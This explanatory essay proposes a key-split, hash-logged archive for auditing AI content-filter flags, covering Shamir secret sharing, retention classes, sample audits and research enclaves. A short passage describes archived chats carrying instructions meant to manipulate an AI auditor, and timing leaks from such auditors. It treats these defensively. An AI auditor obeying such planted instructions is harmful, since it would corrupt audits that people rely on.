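If one organisation held the archive's key, it could open everything. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a way to prevent this. The method can divide a key into five shares so that any three recover it, while any two reveal nothing about it. Physical locks could do the same job, but a cabinet that any three of five people could open would need ten locks, with six keys for each person. If any six of eleven people could open it, it would need 462 locks, with 252 keys for each person.

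Shamir's method works because three points determine a parabola. Someone sharing the secret number 7 chooses two other numbers at random, such as 3 and 2, and draws the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². The secret is the curve's height at x = 0. The five holders receive its heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72.

Suppose the first three holders meet. Their numbers are 12, 21 and 34, with gaps of 9 and 13, so the gap grows by 4 at each step. The gap before 9 must be 5, so the secret is 12 − 5 = 7. Two holders can't do this, because parabolas through their two points can have any height at x = 0. With ordinary whole numbers, the first two could still work out that the secret is odd. Real systems prevent this by using remainders after division by a large prime number, which leaves every possible secret equally likely.

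If any three of five shares are enough to recover the key, the archive can lose two shares and still be opened, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about the key. The archive can also issue new shares for the same key by choosing a different curve with the same height at x = 0. A share stolen before the change then can't be combined with two stolen afterward to recover the key.

The internet's address system protects its most important signing key in a similar way. PTI manages the key, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers from unaffiliated organisations to activate the hardware that holds it. PTI also splits a backup key into seven shares, five of which are needed for recovery, and checks every year that the holders still have them. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the officers describes the key ceremonies,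 which PTI's parent body streams live while witnesses check seals and serial numbers. A failed safe lock once delayed a ceremony by two days.

If opening the archive requires every key holder, one lost key could make it permanently unreadable. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes how an association of cryptographers had to void its election because decrypting the result required all three key holders and one had lost his key. The association then changed the requirement to two of the three.

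A split key can't stop three holders from conspiring, or stop the company from keeping a secret copy of a conversation before encrypting it. A conversation can also leak once the holders have opened it. Each conversation should have its own key, so that opening one doesn't open the rest. The novelist could receive a copy of the key to their own conversation, so that appeals wouldn't each need a ceremony.

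### Risk classes and retention periods

The classes below illustrate how an archive could match retention periods to the reasons for keeping a conversation. No law or standard prescribes this scheme.

| Class | Example | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | The novelist's scene, after a successful appeal | 30 days |
| Not yet reviewed | A classifier's flag that nobody has checked | 90 days |
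| Confirmed violation, little danger | Repeated requests for hateful jokes | 6 months |
| Serious danger | A credible threat against a named person | 2 years |
| Possible evidence of a grave crime | A soldier describes killing prisoners | 10 years, with a review every 2 years |

The six-month period matches the minimum time EU law gives users to complain about a platform's decision. The two-year period is Anthropic's current maximum for keeping the text of any flagged conversation, but here it would apply only to the dangerous ones. The longest period is for international investigations, which often start late. ICC Forum's *The OTP and ICC Can Take Advantage of Open Source Evidence* warns that too much material burdens the lawyers who have to review it and disclose it to the defence, so little material should be kept this long. The archive would exclude child abuse images because the law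 restricts who may hold them.

A company could have an embarrassing conversation deleted sooner by moving it to a lower class. It should therefore record each change of class and the reason for it in the log, and auditors should check some of the changes.

When the period ends, destroying a conversation's key makes any forgotten backup of the encrypted text unreadable. This works only if the archive generates each key independently. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, software computes the keys for a batch of records from one batch key, so it can recompute a destroyed key as long as the batch key survives. Storing 59,450 independent keys of 32 bytes each takes less than 2 megabytes.

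The hash of a deleted conversation stays in the log because removing it would change the root. If someone can still link that hash to the novelist, it may count as personal data. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys is enough to satisfy the GDPR.

### Estimating the error rate from 400 conversations

In the earlier example of a filter that flagged 59,450 items, 84% of the flags were wrong. An auditor could estimate that share from a random sample of 400. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about

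1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 400) = 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points. If 336 of the 400 turned out to be harmless, the auditor could report that between about 80% and 88% of all flags were probably wrong. At three minutes per conversation, this would take 20 hours, compared with almost 3,000 hours to read everything.

The margin of error depends mainly on sample size, so 400 conversations would work almost as well for 10 million flags. Halving the margin requires four times as many conversations. Small groups need their own samples. If 5% of the flagged conversations were in Welsh, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 of them, and the margin for Welsh would be around 16 percentage points.

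The auditor has to draw the sample before the archive deletes anything. Suppose reviewers have already cleared 40,000 of the 49,950 false positives and the archive has deleted them. Only 51% of the remaining 19,450 conversations are false positives, so a sample drawn from them would make the filter look far more accurate than it is.

The auditor should choose the sample, because the company could leave out its worst mistakes. The company should first publish the log's root hash and the total number of entries. The auditor then picks 400 entry numbers at random, and the archive has to produce the conversations whose hashes match those entries. If 1% of the conversations were missing, the auditor would have a 98% chance of asking for at least one of them. The archive would have to keep the 400 conversations until the audit was finished, even if some were due for deletion.

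The margin of error accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. Reviewers may also disagree about whether a scene is fiction or a real plan, so two people should judge each conversation separately, and the auditor should publish how often they disagreed.

### Audits that show nobody the conversations

Recent research proposes ways to check private material without letting a person read it. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) describes a confined AI model that examines a company's data for a regulator and may answer only yes or no. The company and the regulator agree on the model and the question beforehand. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes an outside auditor that computes on encrypted data from AI agents, so it doesn't see users' tasks or histories. This protection assumes that the auditor follows the agreed procedure,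 even if curious about the contents.

A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that such a proof can establish that a model reaches a certain accuracy on a given test set without revealing the model. But someone still has to decide which answers in the test set are correct.

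*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system in which secure hardware signs a record of which model and instructions produced a result, and the record goes into a hash-tree log. A similar record for a safety filter could show which classifier and threshold produced each flag.

Many chats in an archive of flagged content will contain text written to manipulate AI models, which could mislead an AI auditor. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), which uses AI to audit private files inside secure hardware, fixes a hash of the files before the audit starts. This prevents a company from planting new instructions in response to the auditor's questions, but an attacker's conversation may have contained such instructions from the beginning. The time the AI takes to produce each word can also leak what it is reading. AI audits could help human auditors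 choose what to examine, but people would still have to read a sample to measure how often the filter was wrong.

### Research rooms that data cannot leave

Some research, such as a study of how attackers change their wording over several months, needs more than a sample. Researchers could do such work in a secure environment, like those that EU regulators can require, and take away only approved results. The Meta Content Library is the most prominent such environment for social media data, according to Bruns and Vodden, two media researchers in Australia. It covers public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Researchers can analyse the data in an environment run by Meta or in one run by SOMAR, an archive at the University of Michigan.

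Both rooms have serious drawbacks. Since March 2026, SOMAR has charged new users $1,000 to set up access and $371 per month of use, or $5,452 for the first year. Its researchers have to connect to one remote computer and then through it to a second. Bruns found the system slow and the export of results very limited. Meta's room is easier to use, but it erases researchers' working data on the first of every month to deal with posts that users have deleted, which makes long studies difficult.

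Bruns and Vodden also point out that researchers need programming skills, can't combine data from different platforms' rooms, and have no tools for labelling posts by hand. Researchers usually can't even take a small set of posts out, label it, and bring it back. Difficulty with labelling would be the worst of these problems for an archive of flagged chats, because finding false positives means reading and labelling conversations. The archive's room would need labelling tools from the start.

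Researchers also need to know whether the data in the room is complete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) cites earlier work showing that platforms give researchers public data that differs from what ordinary users see. A hash-tree log would at least let researchers check the room's contents against the published entries.

An organisation independent of the AI company should run the room. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes software from OpenMined that lets outsiders analyse a system's user logs. A second version uses secure hardware to keep auditors' test questions secret from the company, so that it can't train its model on them.

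### Cost, harm to reviewers, theft, seizure and new uses

The log is probably the cheapest part of the archive. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per entry, so 59,450 entries would take up about 30 megabytes. Reviewers, key holders and research staff would cost much more. The best way to limit this cost is to audit samples and delete most conversations early. AI companies could pay a fee fixed in advance, so that a critical audit would not reduce the archive's income.

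Sampling also protects reviewers. In the audit of 400, they would read about 64 conversations that broke the rules, instead of 9,500. Some of those 64 could still be very disturbing, so reviewers should be able to see a summary first, blur images, stop at any time and get counselling.

A thief who copied the archive's servers would get only encrypted text and would need three key shares to open it. The danger is greater before encryption, while the conversation is still on the company's own systems, and during an authorised opening, when the separate keys are the best protection.

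Legal seizure is harder to prevent. A court can order the company to save conversations before they reach the archive, as happened to OpenAI in the New York Times case, and splitting the key doesn't prevent that. For conversations already in the archive, the best safeguard is to place the holders so that no country has three of them. The officer writing for APNIC raises a similar concern about the internet's signing key, because both secure facilities are in the United States and its government could keep foreign officers out. But if the holders are spread across countries, an investigator with a good case might need cooperation from three governments. When the holders accept a legal demand, they should release only the keys to the conversations it names.

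The most likely misuse of an archive created to check a filter may be its use for other purposes, because it would also be valuable for training models, screening job applicants or finding a government's critics. The archive's founding rules should list the permitted purposes, and its operators should publish how often they open conversations for each one. The best safeguard is to apply any new purpose only to conversations that users start after the change, so that nobody's old chats are used for something they could not have known about.

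Three holders could still break these rules by decrypting a copy outside the archive, which would leave no entry in the log. The choice of holders is therefore very important. Shamir thought split keys were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". An AI company, a privacy regulator, a digital rights group, a university and a foreign archive would nearly fit this description.
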